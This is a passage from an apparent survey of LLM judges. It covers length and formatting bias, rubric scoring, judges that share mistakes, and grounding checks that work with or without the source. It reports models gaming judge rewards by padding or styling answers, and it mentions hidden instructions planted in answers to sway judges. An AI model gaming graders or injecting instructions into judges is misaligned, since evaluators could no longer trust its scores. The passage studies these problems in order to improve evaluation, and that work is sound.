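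The coefficient also comes from the answers that models happened to write, rather than from an experiment that changed their length. Dubois and colleagues show that this can badly distort the corrected score. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate of this mostly useless set was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9%. The regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that the model would do well if its answers were longer.

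To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on the length coefficient, so that the model term accounts for poor performance first. The penalty had almost no effect on ordinary models and reduced the manipulated win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. Empty or constant outputs have also scored well on leaderboards of this kind. Arena's version should be harder to manipulate this way because all its models share one length coefficient, over which a single developer has little influence.

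The test with brief and wordy instructions is the best reply to the objection that the coefficient isn't causal. The instructions changed the length of the answers, and the corrected scores moved much less than the raw ones, so the regression must capture a good part of what happens when a model writes more. A cleaner test would pad or condense the same answers without changing their content, and check that the corrected scores stay the same. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

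Even with a perfect coefficient, a comparison at equal length might not be what readers want. Dubois and colleagues say their method makes the simplifying assumption that it is. Like the length-matched comparisons described earlier, the method doesn't penalise a model for writing 500 words when 50 would do, or reward it for writing a long answer when the question needs one. Publishing both the raw and corrected scores avoids having to choose between them, and a large gap shows that the model's ranking depends heavily on length.

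The premise about other features is the weakest. Soumik also gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing markdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. Every judge except Llama had a stronger preference for markdown than any preference about length. Llama's two preferences were about equal.

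Formatting can make a text easier to read, so some preference for it might be justified. To check, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of these judges overvalue formatting.

The usual response is to add more terms to the regression. In 2025, Arena added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which a language model rated from very negative to very positive, and the rankings shifted again. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, although the very positive answers may also have been better in other ways.

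Adding terms works only for features that someone has thought of and can measure. Each new term also raises again the question of whether the feature deserves credit, since a numbered list, for example, can make instructions much easier to follow. A different approach is to give the judge a rubric that lists what to look for before it reaches a verdict.

### Training on scores that favour length

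Models trained on a judge's scores can learn its preference for length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that rewarding a model for length alone could reproduce most of the improvement from training it with a reward model trained on human preferences.

Dubois and colleagues found signs of this on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, where the models that lost the most places after the correction were open models trained with human feedback. A version of Mistral that Snorkel had tuned with direct preference optimisation wrote answers 28% longer than the baseline's. It fell eight places as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. But it kept most of its score, and the Tülu 2 models that Hu and colleagues tested at matched length kept most of their improvement, so training on preferences evidently did more than make these models' answers longer.

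Some researchers have tried to remove the effect of length on the reward during training. Dubois and colleagues describe two methods from 2023 and 2024 that train the reward model to predict an answer's length along with its quality, so that it can separate the two. These methods don't work when the judge is a closed commercial model that developers can't retrain. A regression needs only the judge's verdicts. Dubois and colleagues suggest trying it in training as well.

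Developers have also tuned models to appeal to human voters. In 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the Arena. Willison (2025) quotes the Arena's later statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". When the Arena controlled for length, formatting, emojis and tone together, the experimental model fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7, which has a plainer style, rose. Because the correction covered all four at once, it doesn't show how much of the fall was due to length.

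Even without training for style, a developer can fit a model to a leaderboard by testing several versions privately and picking the one whose style voters like best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some developers tested models privately on the Arena and published only selected scores. It also found that makers of proprietary models had more access to the site's data than makers of open ones, which made it easier for them to overfit to its voters.

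Some of the judges Soumik tested would probably still encourage padding if developers used their verdicts as a reward. Developers could run a padding test before training. They should test formatting at the same time, because four of the five judges would also reward a model for adding headings and lists. A length correction wouldn't prevent that.

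## Grading against a rubric

The narrow questions in a rubric might also reduce length bias. A judge deciding whether the water summary gives the number of replaced pipes is less likely to be swayed by length or headings than one deciding how good the summary is. If rubrics removed length bias completely, graders would not need the corrections described above.

### From criteria to a score

According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, the medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Expert criteria are expensive. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that the 2,593 criteria of ResearchRubrics, a benchmark for deep research reports, took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or over an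 hour each. It is cheaper to have a model write the criteria, as Wang and colleagues did for DeepResearchEval, or to have an expert revise a model's draft.

The judge may receive all the criteria at once or one at a time, and for each it answers yes or no or picks one of several levels. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) reviews the evidence on grading law exams and concludes that yes-or-no verdicts agree better with experts than finer scales do. But coarse labels raise agreement partly by discarding information. Two graders who would give an explanation 6 and 9 out of 10 may both call it "adequate" if the only other option is "inadequate".

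Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes a fault. In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score compares the points earned with the maximum possible, as HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains. In symbols,

$$S = \frac{\sum_i p_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\, p_i > 0} p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. The maximum includes only the positive criteria.

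An invented rubric for the water summary might look like this. The last column applies it to the answer with claims (a) to (e).

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the share of homes over the limit | 4 | Yes |
| Says that all the homes over the limit date from before 1950 | 3 | No |
| Gives the correct number of replaced pipes | 2 | No |
| Explains why lead is harmful | 1 | Yes |
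| Contradicts a figure in the utility's report | −5 | Yes |

The answer scores (4 + 1 − 5) / 10, or 0. Without the negative criterion, it would score 0.5. A careless judge might accept "every home built before 1950 exceeds the limit" for the second criterion and add three points. Nagl notes that language models make mistakes when adding, so a program should do the final sum.

A rubric's weights determine how easily good marks on one criterion make up for a failure on another. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, gives 6 points for passing one safety criterion and deducts 5 for failing it, but deducts only 1 for failing a formatting criterion.

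### An experiment with exam questions

Lin (2026) argues in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* that a cheap judge with a rubric grades as reliably as an expensive one. The experiment used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted a rubric for each question from the exam documents, including the official answer where the examiners had published one.

Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, then answered every question at three levels of reasoning effort, which produced six answer sheets. Lin added an empty sheet and a sheet of official answers. Each of these six combinations of model and effort then graded all eight sheets three times, for a total of 3,456 grades.

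The empty sheet always scored zero, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. More reasoning effort raised the marks Luna's answers received from 79.0% to 93.4%, but changing a judge's reasoning effort changed the marks it gave by at most 0.6 percentage points. On the six model-written sheets, the choice of answer explained 95.6% of the variance in scores and the choice of judge only 0.2%. The more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave nearly the same scores as the cheaper judges.

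The 0.2% covers only differences in average leniency. Another 4.3% of the variance comes from judges disagreeing about particular answers. On questions with detailed rubrics, the most generous judge gave an answer, on average, about 9% of full marks more than the strictest one. The 95.6% also includes differences between questions, because Lin pooled the answers to all 24. This share would rise if every model did well on one question and badly on another, even if the judges couldn't tell two answers to the same question apart. The result shows that the judges agreed with each other, but not that they were right, because no human examiner marked the answers.

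Lin also reports no length bias. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the judge. But Sonnet and Luna both earned about 87% of full marks, even though Sonnet's answers averaged about 520 characters and Luna's about 230. Lin concludes that longer answers scored higher because they met more criteria.

This explanation is plausible, but equal averages are weak evidence for it. Sonnet's answers may have been slightly worse, with their length making up the difference. The correlations between length and score are also surprisingly high. If all three Sonnet answers to a question are longer than all three Luna answers, and the two models have the same average rank on score, the rank correlation can't exceed about 0.48. The medians were 0.60 or more, which suggests that Sonnet usually ranked ahead of Luna but scored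 much lower on a few questions. The two models' lengths may instead have often overlapped, or Lin may have included the empty sheet, which is both the shortest and the lowest-scoring. Padding the same answers and grading them again would have been a more direct test.

### Removing the rubric

Lin then removed parts of the rubric for the 12 questions with detailed criteria. When the judges had only the official answer, their reliability (the intraclass correlation) was 0.888, about the same as the 0.880 with the full rubric. When they had neither the criteria nor the official answer, reliability fell to 0.628, scores rose by 7.4% of full marks, and a judge's reasoning effort began to matter. The judges could still tell the answers apart on a mathematics question and one civics question, where they could work out the solution themselves. On questions they could only check against the official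 answer, the differences between scores shrank to about a third.

So the judges mainly needed the official answer, and the detailed criteria added little. But this finding covers few questions, because three of the 12 have no official answer and only five separated the writers well enough for Lin to measure how the spread changed.

An open research report has no official answer, and the exam answers in the experiment were only a few hundred characters long. The essays are the closest comparison. The judges' scores for the six essay writers differed by at most 4% of full marks, whether the judges had a 26-level rubric or no guidance. As Lin says, only human raters could show whether the essays were equally good or the judges missed the differences.

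Lin's results therefore probably apply to the parts of a report that have a known answer, such as the share of homes over the limit. They provide little information about grading a report's choice of evidence or the space it gives each subtopic. On the much longer texts in LongJudgeBench, rubrics helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

### How a rubric can still reward length

Suppose a rubric has ten positive criteria, each worth one point. A short answer that meets five of them scores 5. A long answer that meets eight scores 8, even though it also makes three unsupported claims. If the rubric deducted a point for each unsupported claim, both answers would score 5.

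The three extra criteria may well deserve credit, so the score of 8 isn't strictly length bias. But with only positive criteria, an added paragraph can raise the score and never lower it, as long as the judge applies the criteria correctly. Training a model on such scores therefore encourages longer answers, since each added paragraph might meet another criterion. The penalty for unsupported claims also works only if the judge detects them. If it detects half of them, the long answer averages 6.5 and still wins.

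Errors are hard to catch with a rubric because the people who write it can't foresee them all. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted single errors, such as a wrong dose, into medical answers and scored both versions with the original rubrics. On HealthBench, the most common result was a tie. Counting ties as half, the original scored higher at a rate of 0.599, where 0.5 would mean the rubrics couldn't distinguish the two versions. Criteria written for the particular question did better than generic ones (0.61 against 0.54).

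HealthBench Professional, a later OpenAI benchmark, charges for length directly. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula:

$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000).$$

Here $s$ is the rubric score, at most 1, $\ell$ is the number of characters in the answer, and $c$ is 0.0000294. On a 100-point scale, the formula subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The technical report also applies the formula to HealthBench Hard, with a larger $c$ that raises the deduction to 3.92 points per 500 characters.

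Adjusting scores for length can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench Hard, the medical model KMed-31B scores 25.25 after the adjustment and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 41.21. KMed-31B's answers average about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700, which implies unadjusted scores of about 41.7 and 38.9. The adjustment therefore turns KMed-31B's implied lead of about 3 points into a deficit of about 16.

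The length penalty is the same for a necessary warning as for padding. It discourages text that meets no criterion, but meeting a criterion worth a tenth of the marks offsets the penalty for 3,400 extra characters on HealthBench Professional. In the example with ten criteria, the long answer would have to be over 10,000 characters longer to lose its lead. The formula also gives points to answers under 2,000 characters. An empty reply that met no criteria would get 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), scores are averaged after this adjustment, and only the final average has to stay within the benchmark's range. A few very short replies could therefore slightly raise a model's result.

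### Comparing the grader with physicians

OpenAI also tested whether GPT-4.1 applies HealthBench's criteria as physicians would, using 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709. The F1 for a label combines how often the grader is correct when it uses that label with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 averages the scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer label counts equally. Physicians marked criteria as met in 77% of cases, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right that often but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

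OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, with both figures between 55% and 75%. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of OpenAI's benchmark, gives a slightly less favourable result. On 52 conversations from the original benchmark, its graders had an F1 of 0.667 to 0.674 against physicians, compared with 0.728 between physicians. With so few conversations, this gap could be due to chance.

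These tests cover only 34 of HealthBench's many criteria. They also measure only how well the grader applies a criterion, so they can't reveal what the rubric leaves out, such as a dangerous dose that no criterion mentions.

### When judges share mistakes

Using several judges is a common way to reduce errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time when they always make the same mistakes.

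Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, looked for such shared mistakes in LLMs and decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The researchers compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three LLMs, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All the judges applied the same criteria to nine sets of texts with human labels, for 5,003 combinations of text and criterion.

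The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, but weren't consistently more accurate. In the main test, Jev did significantly better than a language model in 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly worse in 4. The Decider did better in 8 and worse in 5.

Rao and Callison-Burch then took Jev's 12 most confident mistakes from each of the seven sets that use graded scales. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). If their errors had been independent, they would have done so about half the time. For the Decider, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%.

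Some of these mistakes may be reasonable readings, because 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors on texts with several human raters were on items where the raters disagreed. The Decider's training data include labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is related to one of the language models, and this may explain some of the Decider's overlap with those models.

The largest gap between judges and people was on essays by language learners. Luna gave the same level as the human raters 14.1% of the time, DeepSeek 15.0% and Gemini 29.8%. A typical rater matched the average of the others 51.4% of the time. The raters put 36.3% of their marks in the top two levels, but Jev and the language models put at most 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that were not in the criteria.

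Luna was also one of the judges in Lin's experiment, where it agreed closely with the others. Such agreement isn't enough to show that judges are reliable, because in the essay results they agreed with each other more than with people on all seven sets with graded scales. Combining the judges' verdicts was never significantly better than using the most accurate judge alone, so a second judge is a poor check on the first unless someone has shown that it makes different mistakes.

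### When models write the rubric

A bad rubric can make a grader less accurate than having no rubric. According to Chen and colleagues' survey, one team found that simple model-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%. GPT-4o is an old model, so the size of the drop may not apply to current judges. Another team found that replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved the accuracy of several leading models by an average of 27% on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers.

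The second team also found that model-written rubrics tend to focus on surface features like format and length, and leave out requirements that the user didn't state, such as whether a plan is feasible. Length bias can therefore enter through the criteria. If a model adds "gives a comprehensive discussion" to the water rubric, even a judge with no preference for length may give a wordier summary more credit. More computation didn't close the gap between model-written and human-written rubrics.

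The survey also describes a test in which scores were inflated when the same model wrote the rubrics and did the scoring. A model also wrote Lin's rubrics, but it copied most of their content from official exam documents. A model writing criteria for an open report has to work out what a good answer contains without such documents.

### Conditions for relying on a rubric judge

Law exams are a useful comparison for research reports because the answers are long and often allow more than one defensible conclusion. Nagl, who develops rubric judges himself, finds that task-specific guidance improves judges' agreement with human graders the most. In one study of German exams, giving GPT-5 the grading scheme and a sample solution raised its agreement with human graders (weighted kappa) from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. The same material lowered GPT-5.1's agreement,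 so each new judge needs to be tested separately.

An automated judge can miss a fatal error even with good guidance. In a Polish study, a judge that had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three model-written court judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had failed all three, with 8 to 37 points. Nagl recommends deciding before grading which errors should lose the most points, though nobody has tested whether this would have caught the errors in the Polish cases.

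He also recommends asking the judge to quote the passage that earns each credit and having a program check that the passage appears in the answer. This check catches invented quotations but not misreadings. For example, the water answer contains "The utility replaced 3,000 pipes", so a judge could quote it and wrongly award the points for the number of pipes.

Before using a judge, Nagl would test it on answers with a known result:

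- An empty or off-topic answer should score near zero, and the official solution should score high.
- Padding or an invented legal authority shouldn't raise the score.
- A paraphrase shouldn't change it.
- Removing a decisive reason should lower it.
- Instructions to the judge hidden in the answer should have no effect. In one study, such attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time on average.

Lin's experiment included only the empty sheet and the official answers. Nagl would also repeat the grading to check consistency, and compare the judge's grades with those of people who graded independently.

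Comparing whole answers sometimes works better than scoring them against a rubric. In JudgmentBench, another study in Nagl's review, lawyers assessed answers that a model had written at three levels of quality. Their pairwise choices had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended levels, compared with 0.15 for their rubric scores. GPT-5.4's verdicts also matched the lawyers' orderings better when it compared answers in pairs (0.38) than when it used the rubric (0.20). Nagl objects that the levels differed in every quality at once, whereas real answers often differ in which issues they cover, and a rubric captures those differences better.

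A rubric can also penalise a sound answer that the rubric's author didn't foresee. Nagl recommends writing separate criteria for known alternatives and sending unexpected approaches to a human examiner. He found no study that tested whether an automated grader of legal answers gives proper credit to a defensible alternative.

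## Unsupported, false and missing content

Rubrics often miss errors that their authors didn't foresee. A grader can look for such errors directly, but one that is good at finding one kind of fault (unsupported claims, false claims or missing content) may be poor at finding the others.

A claim is supported if it follows from the source the answer was meant to be based on, and true if it matches the facts, so a claim can be either one without the other. An answer is complete if it contains everything a good answer should, and its coverage is the share of that content it contains. The table applies the tests for support and truth to the water answer.

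| Claim | Supported by the utility's report? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The utility tested 500 homes. | Yes | Yes |
| (b) Of these homes, 4% exceeded the limit. | Yes | Yes |
| (c) Every home built before 1950 exceeds the limit. | No | No |
| (d) The utility replaced 3,000 pipes. | No | No |
| (e) Lead harms children's development. | No | Yes |

The source supports two of the five claims, and three are true. The answer is also incomplete. A resident would want to know that all the affected homes date from before 1950, but claim (c) reverses this fact. Claim (d) gives the wrong number of pipes. If the four facts in the utility's report matter equally, the answer's coverage is one half.

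The "true" column assumes the utility's report is accurate. If the utility had miscounted and really tested 480 homes, claim (a) would be supported but false.

Deleting (c), (d) and (e) would leave an answer in which every claim is supported and true, but its coverage would still be one half. A grader that only checks the claims in an answer would give the shortened version full marks. A well-informed judge that had never seen the utility's report would probably pass (e) and might reject (c) as implausible, but it would have no good way to check (d).

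### What a judge can tell from the answer alone

Suppose a judge sees only the water answer and flags claim (d) with probability $q$. If the utility's report gives 300 pipes, flagging the claim is right. If the report gives 3,000, flagging it is wrong. The judge receives the same text in both cases, so $q$ is the same. Over many such pairs, it would catch a share $q$ of the unsupported claims and pass a share $1-q$ of the supported ones. The average of these two shares is its balanced accuracy:

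$$\frac{q + (1-q)}{2} = 0.5.$$

That is no better than guessing. A more capable judge might choose a different $q$, but the average would stay the same.

The argument holds only if nothing in the answer hints at the error. Real errors sometimes leave hints, such as two sentences that contradict each other, so a judge without the source could do somewhat better than 0.5.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much better judges do with the source by giving the same judges the same items with and without it. One item came from RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people have marked the errors. A user had asked what it typically costs to add a storey to a house. The system found three relevant passages but replied that they didn't contain enough information to give a figure. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three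 runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it flagged the reply, because the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows the range across the three judges.

| Measure | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy on 1,100 single claims | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |
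| F1 for locating errors in RAGTruth answers | 0.185–0.217 | 0.336–0.476 |
| Share of the text flagged in error-free answers | 73–80% | 25–57% |

Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini Flash, but the three judges' balanced accuracies differed by at most 0.022 when they graded without the source. The worst judge with the source did much better than the best judge without it.

Giving judges the source reduced false alarms more than it helped them find errors. On the single claims, judges wrongly flagged 43% of supported claims without the source and 15% with it. Together with the balanced accuracies, these rates imply that judges caught about 56% to 60% of unsupported claims without the source and 70% to 74% with it, so they still missed more than a quarter when they could read the source.

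When most claims are sound, a judge with this error rate can give more false warnings than correct ones. If a report makes 50 claims and five are unsupported, the judge would flag three or four of the five, along with about seven of the 45 supported claims, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong.

Kumar and his co-authors work for a company, Hosho, and no outside group has repeated the experiments. The team wrote down 83 specific predictions before running the experiments and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met the standard set in advance, although 50 went in the predicted direction. The team kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm when it wrote them. The team derived numerical predictions from cybernetics, the theory of how machines and organisms regulate themselves, and most of these failed. The evidence for a gap between judges given the source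 and judges without it was much stronger, and the argument for that gap doesn't depend on cybernetics.

On a larger set of RAGTruth answers, Gemini Flash found 514 of 562 marked errors with the source and 366 without it, but this result is less secure because it depends on how found errors are counted. A small language model decided whether each problem the judge reported matched a marked error. When Kumar and colleagues instead counted an error as found if the judge had quoted the marked text, the gain disappeared. Without the source, the judge quoted so much of each answer that it included nearly all the errors, whether or not it had recognised them.

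### Using the judge's own knowledge or a web search

A capable judge can check whether a claim is true by using what it knows and looking up the rest, but a true claim can still be unsupported. Such a judge would confirm claim (e), for example, even though the source doesn't support it. This matters when a user has asked for a summary of one document, or when a company wants its system to answer only from approved material.

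A search can also check whether the source supports a claim, if it finds the source. A public utility's report may be online, but a patient's records or a firm's internal documents won't be. Even with public material, someone would have to tell the judge which passages the system was supposed to use.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, developed a grader for short answers to factual questions. If an answer doesn't match the reference answers, the grader uses a note that a model wrote from Wikipedia passages. The search for these passages uses only the question, so the answer can't influence which evidence is found. They tested the grader on 384 answers that people had labelled as correct or incorrect, and compared it with judges that saw only the reference answers.

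On correct answers, the grader with retrieved facts had an average error of 0.082, compared with 0.198 for the best reference-only judge, where 0 means full marks for every answer and 1 means no marks. On incorrect answers, the grader with retrieved facts did worse, with an error of 0.073 compared with 0.027. Looking up facts therefore helped the grader recognise correct answers missing from the references, but made it slightly more likely to accept wrong ones.

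A judge can also make errors by relying on its own knowledge. On question-answering items from the HaluEval dataset, Kumar and colleagues found that a judge without the source did worse when given the question as well as the answer. It wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers, compared with 20% when given only the answer. They suggest that the question prompted the judge to generate its own answer and reject any that differed. The two prompts were also worded differently, so this explanation is uncertain.

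In the same test, a judge that saw only the answer still reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.79, far above guessing. This is an exception to the argument about unseen sources, and the made-up answers in HaluEval probably read differently from the correct ones. A judge may therefore look reliable without the source on one dataset and fail on another where the errors are harder to spot from the answer alone.

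An answer's own reasoning can't replace a source either. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs’ Judgment of Answer Factuality*, found that weaker judges accepted more incorrect answers when they could read the reasoning behind them. Stronger judges were more selective and sometimes more accurate with the reasoning than without it.

### Choosing what to show the judge

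Developers often have a reference answer and may be tempted to use it instead of the source or alongside it. Kumar and colleagues tested both options on sentences from news summaries, with a human-written summary as the reference. All figures except balanced accuracy are percentages, and the 95% follows from the other two figures in its row.

| Shown with the summary | Incorrect sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
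|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93 | 80 | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95 | 85 | 0.552 |
| Original article | 84 | 31 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference | 93 | 70 | 0.618 |

The judge did no better with the reference alone than with neither text. Adding the reference to the article removed about three-quarters of the article's gain in balanced accuracy. The judge flagged more than twice as many correct sentences with both texts as with the article alone.

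This is probably because two good summaries can include different facts. If an engineer's summary of the water report left out the pipes, a judge relying on it might flag "the utility replaced 300 pipes" even though the report supports the claim. Kumar and colleagues ran each condition with a reference three times and got similar results, but used only one judge and one set of summaries.

A reference worked well when there was only one correct answer. On HaluEval's questions, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with the source and 0.645 with neither. The gain is partly automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference. In LongJudgeBench, references similarly helped judges a lot with checking final answers and much less with comparing long documents. A research report is more like a summary than an answer to a factual question, so a reference report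 could easily lead a judge to flag sound claims.

The judge may not need the whole source. In a test with 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues showed it only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it saw the full text. It also raised slightly more false alarms, 3.73 per error-free answer instead of 3.36, so the result did not meet the criterion set in advance. The detection rates again depend on a model's decisions about which of the judge's complaints match which errors.

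This shortcut works only for claims the answer makes. If the water answer didn't mention pipes, the sentence about the 300 replaced pipes would be unlikely to reach the judge, so the judge couldn't detect the omission. Checking for missing content requires the full source, or at least a list of its main points.

Giving the judge the full source doesn't always help, though. On HaluEval's summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. Kumar and colleagues think the judge couldn't make use of a text that long. Asking the judge to restate the document first lowered the accuracy to 0.665. A judge given a long report together with all its sources may have the same problem.

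### Revising an answer on a judge's feedback

Many systems use the problems a judge flags to revise their answers, so a false alarm can introduce an error. If a judge wrongly flagged the 4% in the water answer, the system might replace a correct figure with an incorrect one.

Kumar and colleagues tested this with IFEval, a set of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as length, format or keywords. Two small open models wrote 1,080 responses that had to meet 1,664 requirements in total. Each model revised its responses once, and the program checked them again.

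| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|
| No revision | 84% |
| From a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| From a judge that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| A correct list of the failed requirements | 90% |

After feedback from the judge without the instructions, the models fixed 90 failed requirements but broke 331 that they had met. When told only to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. In a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell with each round of the judge's bad feedback, from 85.1% to 68.3% over three rounds.

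In practice, a judge is rarely without any information about the task, but it is often given the user's request without the developer's standing instructions. When Kumar and colleagues simulated this on the 300 responses, compliance fell by 8 points, and two repeat runs gave similar drops. On HaluEval questions, the share of correct answers fell from 77% to 73% after feedback from a judge without the source, but it also fell to 74% when the model was only told to revise. There is therefore strong evidence that uninformed feedback is worse than none for following instructions, but only weak evidence that this holds for factual accuracy.

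### Independent evidence from LLM-AggreFact and MiniCheck

The 1,100 single claims in the main test came from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) assembled from ten earlier datasets for *MiniCheck*. Each item has a document, a claim and a human label. Language models wrote most of the claims, and nobody planted errors in them, so the mistakes are ones models really make. The documents include news, interviews, scientific texts and healthcare material.

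The task is to decide whether a document $D$ supports a claim $c$, which in this benchmark is usually a whole sentence. A checker $M(D, c)$ returns 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If there are several documents, the verdict is

$$\max_j M(D_j, c),$$

so the claim passes if at least one document supports all of it. A claim that needs facts from two documents would fail unless someone joined them first. The labels also don't distinguish between a claim that contradicts the document and one that the document doesn't mention, so (d) and (e) in the water answer would both count simply as unsupported.

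The errors can be subtle. According to one summary of an interview, some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert in the interview disagreed only about labour and accepted the point about weather, so the document supports most of the sentence but not all of it.

Tang and colleagues trained small models, called MiniCheck, to detect claims that a document doesn't support. In one of their methods, GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact in a claim, and the fact followed only from the two combined. GPT-4 then wrote a document that included all the sentences and so supported the claim. It also wrote documents that each left out one sentence and usually didn't support the claim. Training on these examples taught the models to check every part of a claim and to combine information from different sentences. The best version, with 770 million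 parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost.

Kumar and colleagues give MiniCheck's published balanced accuracy as 0.750, slightly below the 0.775 to 0.795 that the three newer judges scored when given the source. The comparison is rough because they used a balanced sample, while MiniCheck's figure comes from the full test sets. With 1,100 claims, sampling error alone is about ±2.5 points. Still, far larger models seem to do only modestly better on this task, and some of the remaining errors may come from mistakes in the human labels.

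This evidence is independent of Hosho in that other researchers collected the claims and labels. Supplying the document improved results on all eleven parts of the benchmark that Kumar and colleagues used. MiniCheck's result also confirms that a program given the document can do much better than guessing. But Tang and colleagues always supplied the document, so the estimated size of the gap between judges with and without a source still depends on the Hosho experiments.

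### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark tests whether an answer is supported as a whole. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 1,719 tasks. Each task includes a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to use only that document. An answer counts as accurate only if the document or the request supports every claim that needs support. The water answer would fail because of claims (c) and (d), and (e) would probably count against it too, even though it is true.

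This rule makes long answers harder to pass. If each claim has an independent 98% chance of being supported, an answer with ten claims passes 82% of the time and one with 50 claims passes 36% of the time. Padding an answer with unsupported statements can therefore only hurt its grade, but a long answer with one small error gets the same grade as one that is wrong throughout.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each graded every answer. The score is the share of answers a judge accepted, averaged across the three judges. The judges rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average, and using judges from different companies reduces the effect of this self-preference. On the public tasks, Claude was the only judge to rank Claude 3.5 Sonnet first. But the two Gemini Flash models beat GPT-4o on both the public and private tasks even when GPT-4o was the judge, so self-preference alone doesn't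 explain their lead over it.

Jacovi and colleagues also compared the judges with human labels on about 400 answers. With the best prompt for each judge, GPT-4o accepted 32% of the answers that contained unsupported claims and rejected 17% of the sound ones. Claude accepted 45% and rejected 11%, and Gemini accepted 56% and rejected 5%. Only about 60 of the test answers were unsupported, so these rates are imprecise, and all three judges are now obsolete. But averaging the judges' scores can't correct the leniency they share, which raises the scores of poor models the most.

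An answer can avoid unsupported claims by making hardly any claims. In one example from the paper, the question is why a company's revenue fell, and the answer says only that the company "faced challenges". To prevent this, the benchmark disqualifies an answer if all three judges agree that it doesn't address the request. Disqualifying these answers lowered the scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

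The check probably misses most inadequate answers. Jacovi and colleagues tested it on 450 labelled answers, and judging by the reported error rates, Claude most likely missed 63% of the inadequate ones, Gemini 74% and GPT-4o 81%. The check rejects an answer only if all three models find it inadequate, so it can catch at most the 19% that GPT-4o caught. The team chose this rule to remove only the worst answers and keep the focus on support. A summary with only claims (a) and (b) would probably pass both stages, even though it leaves out the age of the homes and the pipes.

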